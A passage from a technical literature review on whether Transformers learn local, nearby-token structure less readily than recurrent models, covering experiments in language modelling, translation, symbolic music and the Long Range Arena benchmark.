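That memory can help with nearby words too. A model that processes text in separate segments has no context for the first word of each segment, not even the word directly before it. Dai and colleagues measured this effect on One Billion Word, a dataset of shuffled sentences, where text outside the current sentence doesn't help prediction. Removing the memory raised perplexity from 25.2 to 27.1. Some of the apparent weakness on local structure can therefore come from how researchers split the text.

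Transformers generally did well on that collection. The largest Transformer-XL, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 21.8, compared with 30.0 for an LSTM with 1.04 billion parameters and a convolutional input layer. This is evidence against the idea that attention fails whenever short-range structure dominates, although the test doesn't isolate neighbouring words, because sentences also contain dependencies between more distant words.

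In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used small amounts of data, a Transformer improved a great deal when given a component that read the last few tokens in order, with width and depth held equal. This is consistent with the view that attention is slow to learn local patterns from few examples, and the gain on music is too large to dismiss. The experiments can't show that attention is unable to represent those patterns. They also used only one amount of data per task, so they don't show whether more data would have shrunk the gap. Wang and colleagues' broader claim, that attention easily ignores local information, rests on the scores alone, because they never altered the nearby tokens in a trained model's input.

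### Recurrence in translation

Hao, Wang and colleagues made a similar case for machine translation in *Modeling Recurrence for Transformer* (2019). They kept the Transformer's encoder and added a second, recurrent encoder that reads the same source sentence. The decoder attends to the output of both. The best version raised the English–German score from 27.31 to 28.21 BLEU, adding 9.4 million parameters to the original 88 million. On Chinese–English, the score rose from 24.13 to 24.70. Larger models gained 0.4 and 0.5 BLEU.

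At each step, however, the best version uses its current state as a query, attends to the whole source sentence and updates the state with the resulting summary, rather than reading neighbouring words one after another. A word close to the one it last focused on therefore has no built-in advantage over a word at the other end of the sentence. The number of steps doesn't depend on sentence length, and scores stopped rising after eight steps.

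An ordinary recurrent encoder, which does read word by word in both directions, helped much less. With six layers it reached 27.54, a gain of 0.23. Adding Shaw and colleagues' relative positions to the Transformer instead gave 27.64 without any recurrence. The attention-based recurrent encoder scored only 27.72 with six layers, so most of its lead over the ordinary one came from using a single layer. Hao and colleagues attribute the single layer's advantage to the shorter path from the source words to the output. They report no single-layer version of the word-by-word encoder, which might have done better too. All the enlarged models started from the weights of the trained baseline, so extra training may account for part of the gains.

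Hao and colleagues also tested what the encoders had learned about word order. They averaged each encoder's vectors over a sentence and trained a classifier to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped. Accuracy was 71.2% for the standard Transformer, 71.5% with the word-by-word encoder and 72.2% with the best version, compared with 50% for guessing. These differences are small, though averaging may hide some information about order. The word-by-word encoder made a much larger difference when the classifier had to identify which words a sentence contained, raising accuracy from 63.0% to 77.5%. In this test, recurrence seems to have helped preserve the identity of the words far more than their order.

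## Do Transformers fall behind on music?

A small Transformer did badly on the Nottingham folk tunes, where each element of the sequence is a frame. On piano performances encoded as events, original Transformers predict better than LSTMs. The encoding determines which notes sit next to each other in the sequence, so a weakness on neighbouring tokens can harm a model's predictions much more in one encoding than in another.

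### How well does repeating the last frame work?

Suppose four notes are always sounding on an 88-key piano, and each lasts a quarter note on average before another replaces it. With four frames per quarter note, each note has a one in four chance of ending at the next frame. A rule that repeats the last frame therefore gets 75% of the notes right without using any information about melody or harmony.

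In the same example, a model that ignores the past and treats each key separately can only give every key its average chance of sounding, 4/88. A model that uses the last frame can give each key that was sounding a 3/4 chance of continuing and each of the 84 silent keys a 1/84 chance of starting, which more than halves the loss per frame.

| Frames per quarter note | Notes that repeating gets right | Loss without the last frame | Loss with the last frame |
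|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 87.5% | 16.3 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 93.8% | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The music is the same in all three rows. A finer grid only adds more copies of each note, and copies are easy to predict. In *A study on LSTM networks for polyphonic music sequence modelling*, Ycart and Benetos (2017) found that trained LSTMs predicted better at higher sampling rates because more notes carried over from one step to the next.

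Crestel and Esling (2016), in *Live Orchestral Piano, a system for real-time orchestral music generation*, tested the repeat rule on real orchestral scores. Their accuracy measure divides the number of correct notes by the total of correct, wrong and missed notes. The rule scored 61.8% with four frames per quarter note and 76.4% with eight. Even on the frames where something changed, it scored 50.7%, because several instruments often hold a chord while another plays the melody. *A database linking piano and orchestral MIDI scores* (Crestel, Esling and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one note in five changes. The rule gets four notes right, gets one wrong and misses one, so its accuracy is 4/6. Crestel and Esling also trained restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of neural network, which scored lower than the rule in all three cases.

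In the piano example, ignoring the last frame raises the loss by 8.6 nats. The increase is smaller on real tunes, because the notes of a chord help predict one another. Still, the standard Transformer's loss on Nottingham was only 0.97 nats per frame higher than the R-Transformer's, so it was probably using the last frame, though less well than it could have.

### What counts as local in other encodings?

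In the chorale encoding described earlier, the four voices take turns, so the token directly before a soprano note is a bass note from the previous step. The soprano's own previous note is four tokens back. One beat earlier is 16 tokens back, and one bar of four beats is 64. A previous-token head would therefore attend to another voice instead of the same voice's previous note, which is the one most likely to continue.

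In an event encoding, a held note produces no tokens between its start and its end. The model therefore doesn't have to learn that notes continue from one time step to the next, as a frame model does, and copying the last event is rarely a good prediction. But the model must track which notes are still sounding, and the event that started one of them may be dozens of tokens back.

Repeated motifs are even further away. At 2,000 events per minute, a two-second bar takes about 67 tokens, so a motif that returns after eight bars is more than 500 tokens back.

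Other encodings mark bars and positions within the bar. *A Traditional Approach to Symbolic Piano Continuation* (Zhou-Zheng, Backsund and colleagues, 2025) used one of these and typically needed 200 to 1,200 tokens for 16 bars of piano music, or about 12 to 75 per bar. *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier, 2025) encoded pieces for several instruments by writing out one instrument's whole part before the next, so a melody note and a bass note that sound together can be thousands of tokens apart. With this encoding, a built-in preference for nearby tokens would favour notes in the same part over notes in other parts at the same moment.

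### Relative attention in Music Transformer

Scales, arpeggios and repeated motifs have similar spacing wherever they occur in a piece. Magenta, Google's research project on machine-made music and art, explained on its blog that the original Transformer struggles with these patterns because it relies on absolute timing signals. Huang and colleagues therefore gave Music Transformer the relative vectors of Shaw and colleagues, with one learned vector for each offset between positions. In the chorales, the vector for four positions back can mark the same voice at every step. Their main model kept global attention and had no recurrent or convolutional layers.

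Shaw and colleagues' implementation needed too much memory for long pieces because it stored a separate copy of the offset vector for every pair of positions. With 2,048 tokens and 64 coordinates per head, these copies take about 1.1 gigabytes per head. Huang and colleagues instead multiplied every query directly by the 2,048 offset vectors, which take only 0.52 megabytes, and then shifted the results into the right columns.

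For three tokens a, b and c, let b₁ be the product of b's query and the vector for one place back. The multiplication gives one row per query, with columns for two, one and zero places back. Dashes mark products for positions before the start:

– – a₀ | – b₁ b₀ | c₂ c₁ c₀

Attention needs one column per key, so that b₁ stands under a and b₀ under b. The solution is to put a zero at the start of each row, read all twelve entries in order and cut them into rows of three:

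0 – – | a₀ 0 – | b₁ b₀ 0 | c₂ c₁ c₀

Removing the first row gives the required arrangement, and the causal mask hides the leftover entries. The longest sequence that fitted on a 16-gigabyte GPU grew from 650 tokens to 3,500. The attention scores still need memory proportional to the square of the sequence length.

### Results on chorales and piano performances

On the Bach chorales, Huang and colleagues compared their models with Coconet, a convolutional network. The table gives validation loss in nats per note.

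| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coconet, predicting from left to right | 0.436 |
| Transformer with sinusoidal vectors added | 0.417 |
| Transformer with sinusoidal vectors as extra coordinates | 0.398 |
| The same, with voice labels | 0.370 |
| Transformer with relative attention | 0.357 |
| The same, with extra coordinates and voice labels | 0.347 |
| The same, with relative pitch and time | 0.335 |

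Even the plain Transformer beat the convolutional network. Relative attention lowered its loss by 0.060, but extra coordinates and voice labels alone lowered it by 0.047. Much of the plain model's difficulty was apparently in tracking time and which voice came next. The plain model's generated music failed to keep the regular four-voice grid, which is a local error, while the relative model's music kept it. The relative model's token vectors were also twice as wide, so its extra size may explain part of the gain.

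The piano comparison includes two recurrent models, which the chorale comparison lacks. Huang and colleagues used about 1,100 performances from a piano competition and trained the models on passages of 2,000 events. The losses are in nats per event.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.969 |
| LSTM with attention | 1.959 |
| Transformer, global attention | 1.861 |
| Transformer, local attention | 1.863 |
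| Transformer, relative global attention | 1.835 |
| Transformer, relative local attention | 1.840 |

The plain Transformer beat the LSTM by 0.108 nats, and relative attention improved on that by another 0.026. The LSTM had three layers of 1,024 units and, by a rough estimate, more weights than the Transformer, so model size doesn't explain the result. Global and local attention did about equally well, but "local" meant blocks of 512 tokens, with each block also attending to the one before. In most cases, a position could therefore attend to at least 15 seconds of music, far more than its immediate neighbours.

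Relative attention helped much more when the model had to turn a given melody into a full performance, lowering the loss from 2.066 to 1.786.

The models ranked in a different order in a listening test. Listeners heard two continuations of the same opening, each 10 to 15 seconds long, and chose the more musical one. Continuations from each source appeared in 90 of the 180 comparisons.

| Source | Wins | Ties | Losses |
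|---|---|---|---|
| Real performances | 61 | 6 | 23 |
| Transformer with relative attention | 52 | 6 | 32 |
| LSTM | 39 | 6 | 45 |
| Plain Transformer | 17 | 4 | 69 |

The plain Transformer predicted real performances better than the LSTM but produced less convincing music. It lost to the LSTM 22 to 5 in direct comparisons. That result fell just short of the strict threshold for significance, but the difference across all comparisons was significant. The music was probably less convincing partly because the loss measures each prediction after a correct history, while a model generating music continues from its own output, including its mistakes.

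The short excerpts may also have favoured the LSTM. Magenta describes the LSTM's output as plausible for a few seconds, but it lost the opening motif almost immediately. The relative Transformer beat the plain one by 23 to 6, so changing the position scheme was enough to fix much of what listeners disliked. The relative Transformer's 18 to 11 lead over the LSTM was not statistically significant.

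### Measuring distance in pitch and time

In the version with the best chorale result in the table, Huang and colleagues also added the time gap and pitch interval between two notes to the attention calculation. These depend on the notes themselves, so the memory-saving rearrangement no longer works, and Huang and colleagues used this version only on chorales.

Guo, Kang and Herremans (2023), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Inspired Music Embedding Space and a Novel Attention Mechanism*, took up the idea in their RIPO Transformer, short for "relative index, pitch and onset". They compute a vector for each interval and time gap from sines and cosines, pass it through a learned matrix and add two terms to the relative attention score:

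score = (q · k + index term + pitch term + onset term) / √d

The index term depends on how many tokens apart two notes are, and the onset term on how much time separates their starts. If a melody plays C–D–E and later F–G–A, the pitch term can treat the two motifs alike because their intervals are the same, even though all the pitches differ.

Guo and colleagues trained two-layer models to predict the next note's pitch and duration in about 10,200 melodies, all single lines without chords. The table gives the test loss for pitch and duration combined, in nats per note.

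| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| RIPO | 2.367 |
| RIPO without relative pitch | 2.381 |
| RIPO without relative index | 2.398 |
| RIPO without relative onset | 2.686 |
| RIPO without relative pitch or onset | 2.679 |
| Best Music Transformer | 2.405 |
| Best linear-attention Transformer | 2.880 |

The ablation overstates what relative onset adds to an ordinary Transformer, because the other parts of RIPO evidently work badly without the onset term. Removing relative onset raises the loss by 0.319, by far the largest increase of the three. But RIPO without relative pitch or onset has a loss 0.274 higher than Music Transformer's, even though both use the relative index. The full RIPO's lead over Music Transformer, 0.038 nats per note, is a better guide.

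The difference was larger in generated music. Under one sampling method, 67% to 71% of the four-note pitch groups in Music Transformer's melodies were repeats, compared with 29% for RIPO and 33% in real melodies. The baseline models could clearly copy earlier notes, but they copied too much and often got stuck in endless loops. After Guo and colleagues adjusted the sampling to reduce the baseline's loops, 25 listeners still rated RIPO's melodies at 3.57 out of 5 and the baseline's at 2.80.

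Guo and Dixon (2025) applied a similar idea to music for several instruments in *Moonbeam*, a model trained on 81,600 hours of data. Each note is a single token with six attributes, including its start time, pitch and loudness. Moonbeam rotates queries and keys by these attributes, using different attributes for different groups of heads, whereas RoPE rotates them by token position. Two notes in the same chord therefore have a time distance of zero, wherever they are in the sequence.

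Guo and Dixon replaced this scheme with standard attention in the 309-million-parameter version, keeping the number of parameters about the same. Perplexity rose from 2.423 to 2.512, an increase in loss of 0.036 nats. The gain from musical distances is therefore small at this scale too, although it remains with far more data than RIPO had.

### Recurrence around attention

de Berardinis, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling long- and short-term structure in symbolic music with attention and recurrence*, kept attention for distant structure and used LSTMs for nearby notes. Their model has three stages:

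1. An LSTM reads the tokens in order, which replaces the position embedding and gives each token's vector information about what came just before.
2. A single attention layer, applied four times with the same weights as in the Universal Transformer, relates notes across the whole piece.
3. Another LSTM reads the result in order and prepares the next prediction.

They tested it on MAESTRO, a collection of 1,281 classical piano recordings in note form. They rounded the timing to sixteenth notes, wrote out the notes of each chord one after another, and trained on whole pieces, which averaged 5,074 tokens.

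| Model | Parameters | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.42 million | 3.42 |
| LSTM with attention | 1.52 million | 3.31 |
| Transformer | 1.00 million | 3.08 |
| Universal Transformer | 0.54 million | 3.07 |
| Hybrid | 1.31 million | 2.44 |

The Transformer beat the LSTM here as well, with fewer parameters, but the hybrid beat both by a wide margin. This is the strongest result in music for adding recurrence to attention. However, all the Transformers used linear attention, which takes less compute but lacks the softmax that lets a standard head put nearly all its weight on one token. In Guo and colleagues' melody experiments, linear attention did much worse than Music Transformer. The hybrid's LSTMs may therefore have made up for a weakness of linear attention that standard attention doesn't share.

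The comparison also has no Transformer with relative positions and no hybrid with only one of the two LSTMs. The perplexities de Berardinis and colleagues report add some doubt, because they don't match the cross-entropies. A cross-entropy of 2.44 nats should give a perplexity of 11.5, but they report 61.8. They may have averaged perplexities over separate pieces, which would give extra weight to the hardest ones.

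### Newer recurrent models

Since 2023, researchers have developed recurrent models that train in parallel almost as easily as Transformers. One of them, RWKV, carries a fixed-size state from token to token, and state-space models such as Mamba work similarly. *MusicRWKV* (2026) notes that few researchers have used RWKV for music, and the comparisons so far don't isolate the effect of the architecture.

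The most informative comparison is a blind listening test from a 2025 competition, in which models had to continue four bars of piano music for another twelve. Zhou-Zheng and colleagues entered an RWKV model with 20 million parameters, trained for 46 hours on a single consumer GPU. Twenty listeners rated it alongside other models, including the Anticipatory Music Transformer, which has 780 million parameters. The RWKV model and the Transformer did not differ significantly in musicality (3.50 and 3.45 out of 5) or in coherence with the opening (3.57 and 3.70).

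A recurrent model can evidently match a Transformer 39 times its size on short piano pieces. But the RWKV model had trained only on solo piano music in the competition's format, while the Transformer was a general model for many instruments. Zhou-Zheng and colleagues attribute the RWKV model's performance to better data and a narrower task. Each team picked its best sample out of eight for every opening, so the test is weak evidence of typical output.

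Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier compared a 35-million-parameter RWKV model with Transformers of 20 to 54 million parameters on filling in missing bars. For four-bar gaps, the RWKV model's pitch content was closer to the original than that of MIDI-GPT, one of the Transformers, with a similarity of 0.605 against 0.374. MIDI-GPT was slightly closer on rhythm, at 0.952 against 0.939. Both models trained on the GigaMIDI collection. However, MIDI-GPT has only 20 million parameters and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the RWKV model has no fixed limit, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence either.

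Lee, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring State-Space-Model based Language Model in Music Generation* that a Mamba-based model learned much faster than a Transformer when computing resources were limited. Their tokens represent recorded sound instead of notes, so the result doesn't directly apply to scores.

Some researchers have the opposite worry from Wang and colleagues. *Diffusion-based Symbolic Music Generation with Structured State Space Models* (2025) combines Mamba with attention on the grounds that Mamba alone may lose local details of melody and harmony.

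### Is the shortfall limited to small frame datasets?

Among the experiments that measured prediction loss, a standard Transformer did worse than recurrent or convolutional networks only on Nottingham. The dataset's small size alone doesn't seem to explain this, since the chorales are also a small collection and the plain Transformer beat a convolutional network on them. The cause may be the whole-chord frames, which put much of the useful information exactly one step back. But none of these studies encoded the same pieces both ways and trained the same models on each version, so differences in the music, model size or tuning could also be responsible.

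Relative attention lowered the loss on the chorales by 0.060 nats per note, or 0.24 nats for the four notes of each time step. If relative positions helped the Transformer as much on Nottingham, which is only a rough guess, they would close about a quarter of its 0.97-nat gap to the R-Transformer.

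## Do trained language models learn to use nearby tokens anyway?

Attention starts with no preference for nearby tokens, but having one helps a model predict its training text. Several studies have measured whether trained models learn to rely most on the latest tokens, a tendency called recency bias, and how much training this takes.

### Which positions drive a prediction?

Rahimi and colleagues measured how much each input position contributes to a trained model's next-word prediction, layer by layer. Their method, layer conductance, starts with every token's input vector set to zero and gradually changes these vectors to their real values. At each step, it measures how much the vector at each position in a given layer changes and how strongly the predicted token's score responds to that change. It multiplies the two and sums the results over all steps to get each position's contribution.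 If the score rises from 1 to 5 and changes at the last position account for 3 of those 4 points, that position's share is 0.75.

Some words matter more than others regardless of position. To control for this, Rahimi and colleagues slid a ten-word window along each text, one word at a time, and averaged only over words that had appeared in all ten positions. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which have absolute position embeddings, and Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, which have RoPE, on eight texts of 310 to 957 words.

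If all positions mattered equally, the last two words of the window would have a combined share of 0.2, but in the early layers they had about 0.3 to 0.4. Their share rose with depth in all four models, and in the final layer the last word alone had nearly all of it. The opening words also had a larger share in the early layers, above 0.25 for the first two words in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but it fell with depth. Windows of 50 words gave similar results.

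The final-layer figure is limited evidence of a preference for nearby words. A language model computes its prediction from the last position's final vector alone, so that position must get all the credit in the final layer. By then, its vector also contains information that attention has collected from earlier words. Because each score applies to a position inside the network, not to the word that entered there, part of the rise with depth reflects information moving to the last position. The early layers are a better guide to which words the model uses, and the preference for nearby words there is moderate.

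When Rahimi and colleagues scrambled the words of one story, the profiles hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99 between texts. The models evidently favoured recent positions even when word order held no useful clues, which suggests a fixed bias rather than a response to the content. But a correlation over ten positions with one tall peak will be high as long as the peak stays in the same position, even if its height changes. Rahimi and colleagues also report no profiles for untrained models, which have a peak at the last token too. Chowdhury's comparison of untrained and pretrained Qwen2 models is therefore better evidence that training creates some of the preference.

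Attribution also can't measure how much worse a prediction would be without a given word, but we can measure this by hiding part of the input. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with next-token predictions that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters made correctly and confidently. They then masked all but the most recent tokens to find the shortest context that still gave the same confident answer. In texts of up to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of the predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

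This shows that trained models can make most of their easy predictions from a small part of the context. The shortest context that Vakilian and colleagues tried was 32 tokens, so the result doesn't isolate the role of immediate neighbours. They also left out wrong and uncertain predictions, which probably favours short contexts. When they required the model's whole probability distribution, not just its top choice, to stay nearly the same, the model often needed more context.

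### Local statistics come first

The nearest word is the only one a Transformer can use without attention. When the model predicts the word after "can", the vector for "can" is already at the position where it makes the prediction, and the residual connection carries that vector through every layer. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched trained models for the parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone, and found them mainly in the first layer's feed-forward network. In the *Wall Street Journal* figures given earlier, the nearest word helped far more than the next nearest, so a Transformer needs attention only for the smaller benefit of the next nearest word.

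Heads that attend to specific nearby tokens appear later in training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that a two-layer attention-only model first learned pairs of adjacent tokens, then longer and gapped combinations, and only then formed previous-token heads. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studied a simplified Transformer that had to use the last two tokens. Both first-layer heads began by attending evenly to all tokens, then settled on the most recent one. The loss stopped falling for a while before one head moved to the token before it.

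*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests whether this order is unique to Transformers. It compares Transformer, Mamba and RWKV models trained on the same web text in the same order. The models had 130 to 169 million parameters, and each architecture had six runs. In all three architectures, predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two models gave to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models had different architectures.

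If the Transformer were much slower than recurrent models to learn short word sequences, it should have lagged behind them here, but it didn't. However, two models can agree this closely and still differ in loss, since much of the agreement comes from both giving common words high probability and rare words low probability. Step 80 is also not very early, because at 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the models had already trained on 42 million tokens. That is more than forty times the number of words in the Penn Treebank training set that Wang and colleagues used.

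### Are locally predictable languages easier to learn?

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, approached the question from the side of the data. They changed how much the nearest words reveal about the next one and measured how well models learned the result. Their measure is m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who knows the true statistics of the language but sees only the preceding m − 1 symbols:

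Hₘ = average of −log p(next symbol | preceding m − 1 symbols)

For a small example, suppose we choose two letters by coin toss, each *a* or *b*, and write each letter twice. The possible strings are aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. If we swap the second and third letters of every string, we get a second language: aaaa, abab, baba and bbbb. Both languages have four equally likely strings, so the total uncertainty is 2 bits in each. In the first language, a letter matches the one before it with probability 5/6, averaged over the three places where a letter follows another, so the 2-local entropy is 0.65 bits, leaving aside the end of the string. In the second language, the preceding letter doesn't help predict the next one, and the 2-local entropy is 1 bit. With m = 3, the second language's local entropy drops to zero, because each letter that has two letters before it repeats the first of them.

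Someya and colleagues did the same to about five million tokens of newspaper text. They reversed the sentences or shuffled their words according to fixed rules, producing 124 versions in all. Every rearrangement can be undone, so an ideal model would predict all the versions equally well. Only the local entropy differs:

| Version of the text | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 2.98 |
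| Shuffled within windows of 3 | 3.68 |
| Shuffled within windows of 7 | 4.03 |
| Shuffled across the whole sentence | 4.60 |

They then trained a four-layer Transformer and a one-layer LSTM on each version. Both did worse as local entropy rose. Differences in 4-local entropy accounted for 91.5% of the variation in the Transformer's loss and 92.2% in the LSTM's. *Mission* (2024) had earlier found a similar order for GPT-2, whose perplexity was lowest on unshuffled English and higher for wider shuffling windows.

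In a second experiment, Someya and colleagues generated strings from 225 random automata that emit symbols with fixed probabilities, which let them calculate the local entropy exactly. Both architectures again tended to do worse on languages with higher local entropy. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.70 for the LSTM and from 0.29 to 0.86 for the Transformer, depending on the size of the automaton and the value of m. The Transformer was also consistently further from the true probabilities than the LSTM. This fits the idea that attention learns local patterns less efficiently, but recurrent networks also suit automata because both update a state one symbol at a time.

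### Is that a bias towards locality?

Someya and colleagues conclude that both architectures have an inductive bias towards local predictability. They point out that their evidence is a correlation, and at least two other explanations are possible.

Almost any method learns more easily from short contexts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000 one-word contexts but 100 million two-word ones, so each longer context occurs less often in the same amount of text. A program that only counts word combinations would have the same difficulty. This could explain why two such different architectures gave almost the same result.

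The shuffled texts are also more complicated. Someya and colleagues used a separate rearrangement for each window in a sentence, and for whole-sentence shuffling they used a separate one for each sentence length. To recover the original order, a model would have to learn all of these rules. Reversal needs only one rule and barely changes the local entropy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of local entropy from the effect of more complicated rules.

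*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler languages to test distance more directly. Each language has six letters and a few rules for making groups of three. The first letter of each group is random, and a rule determines the other two. For example, the rule "move one letter on, then two more" would give abd, bce and so on, starting again at *a* after *f*.

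In the control version of a language, all the groups from one rule come first, then all the groups from the next. In the "k-back" version, k + 1 of these sequences alternate letter by letter, much as the swap above turned aabb into abab. The letter that helps predict the next one is exactly k + 1 places back, and the k nearest letters give no information about it. Each k-back version has the same total entropy as its control.

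GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters learned every version, for every k from 1 to 8. Their final loss was within 1% of the best possible value, about 0.596 nats per letter. But they took longer to learn the k-back versions, and the delay grew with k. Their loss on these versions stayed at the level of random guessing, 1.79 nats, for a while, but it never stayed there for long on the controls. The gap was wide during the first 5,000 training steps, or one full pass through the 80,000 training sentences.

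GPT-2 learns short-range patterns faster than long-range ones, although nothing in the attention formula favours them. In this experiment, the bias affected how fast the model learned but not how well it predicted in the end. Distance may not be the only reason the long-range patterns took longer to learn, because in a control sentence the same rule applies for a long stretch, while in an 8-back sentence the model has to switch between nine rules at every letter. The study also includes no recurrent network, so it doesn't show whether an LSTM would have a stronger bias towards short-range patterns.

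McInnerney and colleagues suspect the preference comes from predicting one token after another. DeBERTa-v3, a Transformer that reads in both directions and fills in hidden tokens, learned the k-back versions about as fast as the controls, though it also handles position differently. Two older models of this kind, BERT and RoBERTa, never did better than random guessing. McInnerney and colleagues think these models' attention started out spread evenly over about 1,000 letters, so the first layer blended everything into the same average.

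A causal mask prevents this near the start of a sentence, where only a few tokens are visible. The mask might also explain the effect of distance. A model can use the preceding letter starting at the first position, where that letter gets all the attention weight. If a letter depends on the one nine places earlier, the model can't predict it until position 9, where nine letters share the weight. Shorter dependencies therefore occur more often in short contexts, where fewer letters share the weight.

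### Detecting a moved word

In *Assessing the Ability of Self-Attention Networks to Learn Word Order*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019) noted that earlier claims about self-attention's weakness with word order rested mainly on theory. To test these claims, they moved one randomly chosen word in an English sentence and trained models to identify its original and new positions.

Yang and colleagues compared a GRU, ordinary self-attention with position embeddings, and directional self-attention, which uses masks so that a word attends only to one side at a time. All encoders had six layers of width 512. They trained one set of encoders directly on seven million altered sentences. They trained another set on translation, froze it, and then trained only a small output layer to find the moved word. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which each model found both positions.

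| Encoder | Trained on moved words | Trained on English–German | Trained on English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 68.2 | 33.9 | 29.0 |
| Self-attention | 60.1 | 41.6 | 32.8 |
| Self-attention, no position embedding | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Directional self-attention | 68.0 | 39.7 | 31.2 |
| Directional, no position embedding | 62.8 | 40.1 | 31.0 |

When trained directly on the task, self-attention learned more slowly than the GRU and scored 8 percentage points lower. The gap remained even with seven million examples. After training on translation, however, self-attention had kept more information about word order than the GRU. What a model learns about word order therefore depends on its training objective as well as its architecture.

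Directional self-attention is ordinary attention with masks, and the masks alone almost closed the gap with the GRU in the first column. Even without position embeddings, it did better than unmasked attention with them. Yang and colleagues attribute the GRU's advantage to recurrence and describe directional self-attention as a way of adding recurrence to attention, but it has no hidden state. The weakness in this experiment therefore seems to affect mainly unmasked encoders, and language models that predict the next token already have a mask.

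The task also tests more than local structure. A model can detect that a word doesn't fit its new neighbours, but it must also find the word's original position, which may be far away. The encoders trained on translation became less accurate the further the word had moved. Yang and colleagues suggest that translation depends more on local patterns such as phrases, so the encoders lose some information about long-distance order. A follow-up, *How Does Selective Mechanism Improve Self-Attention Networks?* (2020), found that self-attention gave most weight to words less than three places away, although the moved words had moved 8.7 places on average. The learned preference for nearby words seems to have made the original position harder to find.

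### Is it better to have no built-in preference?

Hill (2024), in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, argues that attention's lack of a local bias may be an advantage. Transformers model language better than recurrent networks do, even though language is full of local dependencies and recurrent networks are predisposed to find them. Hill suggests that local dependencies are so common that perhaps any model can learn them given enough text, which would make the recurrent network's head start too small to notice at scale. A bias towards local dependencies is also by definition a bias against distant ones, which are rarer and therefore harder to learn. On this view, architectures should be designed with the rare patterns in mind, since models can learn the common ones from data.

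Michaelov and colleagues found matching learning phases, which supports the claim about abundance, at least for models trained on tens of millions of tokens or more. Hill's point about distant dependencies is too strong as a definition, but it holds within a single attention head, where more weight on neighbours leaves less for other tokens. A whole model can combine parts that use only neighbouring tokens with parts that use the full context. Li and Cotterell's hybrids, for example, handled both local and long-range patterns.

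A model whose architecture doesn't favour nearby tokens may still learn to favour them in training. Vakilian and colleagues argue that training on text that is mostly predictable from nearby words biases models towards continuations that fit the local context. They tested this by detecting cases where distant context mattered and raising the probability of the tokens that this context made more likely. Answers to questions about long texts improved, which suggests that distant context had been having too little influence on the models' predictions.

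Even if a model can learn from data to favor nearby tokens, building in that preference should help when data is scarce. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested this in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, using small Transformers with 13.7 million parameters, trained on 10 or 100 million words of mostly speech and children's material. They multiplied each attention weight by a retention factor that falls with distance, and compared models with the same starting weights and the same order of training data.

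A decay that began immediately raised the loss slightly, by 0.007 nats per token. The models also made many spelling errors, evidently because the decay disrupted links between the subwords of a single word. Leaving the ten most recent tokens at full strength and weakening only those further back lowered the loss by 0.014 nats with 10 million words of training text and by 0.021 with 100 million. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, rose by 1.0 and 2.3 percentage points respectively. It did not fall significantly in any category of grammar.

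After the same amount of training, models given the preference for recent words in advance had a lower loss than models that had to learn it from data. But the difference was small, about the size of the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding LocalRNN reduced the loss by 0.37 nats per word on the Penn Treebank. The datasets and units differ, but the contrast suggests that most of LocalRNN's benefit didn't come from a preference for recent words.

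Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink with billions of words of training text, because a model can then learn the preference for nearby tokens from the data alone. Their results don't yet show this, since the gain was larger with 100 million words than with 10 million. But both sets of models trained for the same number of steps, so the models given 10 million words went through their text about 200 times instead of 20, and that repetition may have hidden part of the benefit.

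## Do pretraining and more data close the gap?

Recurrent and convolutional networks have a built-in preference for nearby tokens, while most Transformers have to learn one. If that is the main difference, a Transformer should catch up once it has enough to learn from. Researchers have tested this on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark on which Transformers trained from scratch scored about 30 percentage points below newer architectures.

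### Six tasks with one label per input

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, set six classification tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens:

- **ListOps:** work out the value of nested operations on single digits, such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], which equals 4.
- **Text:** decide whether a film review is positive or negative, reading it one byte (roughly one letter) at a time.
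- **Retrieval:** decide whether a citation links two scientific papers, reading 4,000 bytes of each.
- **Image:** name the object in a small greyscale photograph, given as a row of 1,024 pixels.
- **Pathfinder:** decide whether a dashed line connects two dots in an image of the same size.
- **Path-X:** do the same in an image of 16,384 pixels.

Random guessing gives 10% on ListOps and Image and 50% on the rest. To keep comparisons simple, Tay and colleagues excluded pretraining and data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. Each model therefore started from random weights and had only one label per input to learn from.

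To check that the tasks need distant tokens, Tay and colleagues measured the average distance over which a trained Transformer attends, and it was long on every task. But attention spread evenly over 1,024 positions has an average distance of about 341, so a long average may only mean that the model never learned which positions to attend to. Tay and colleagues also note that a better model might attend over shorter ranges.

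### State-space models and MEGA

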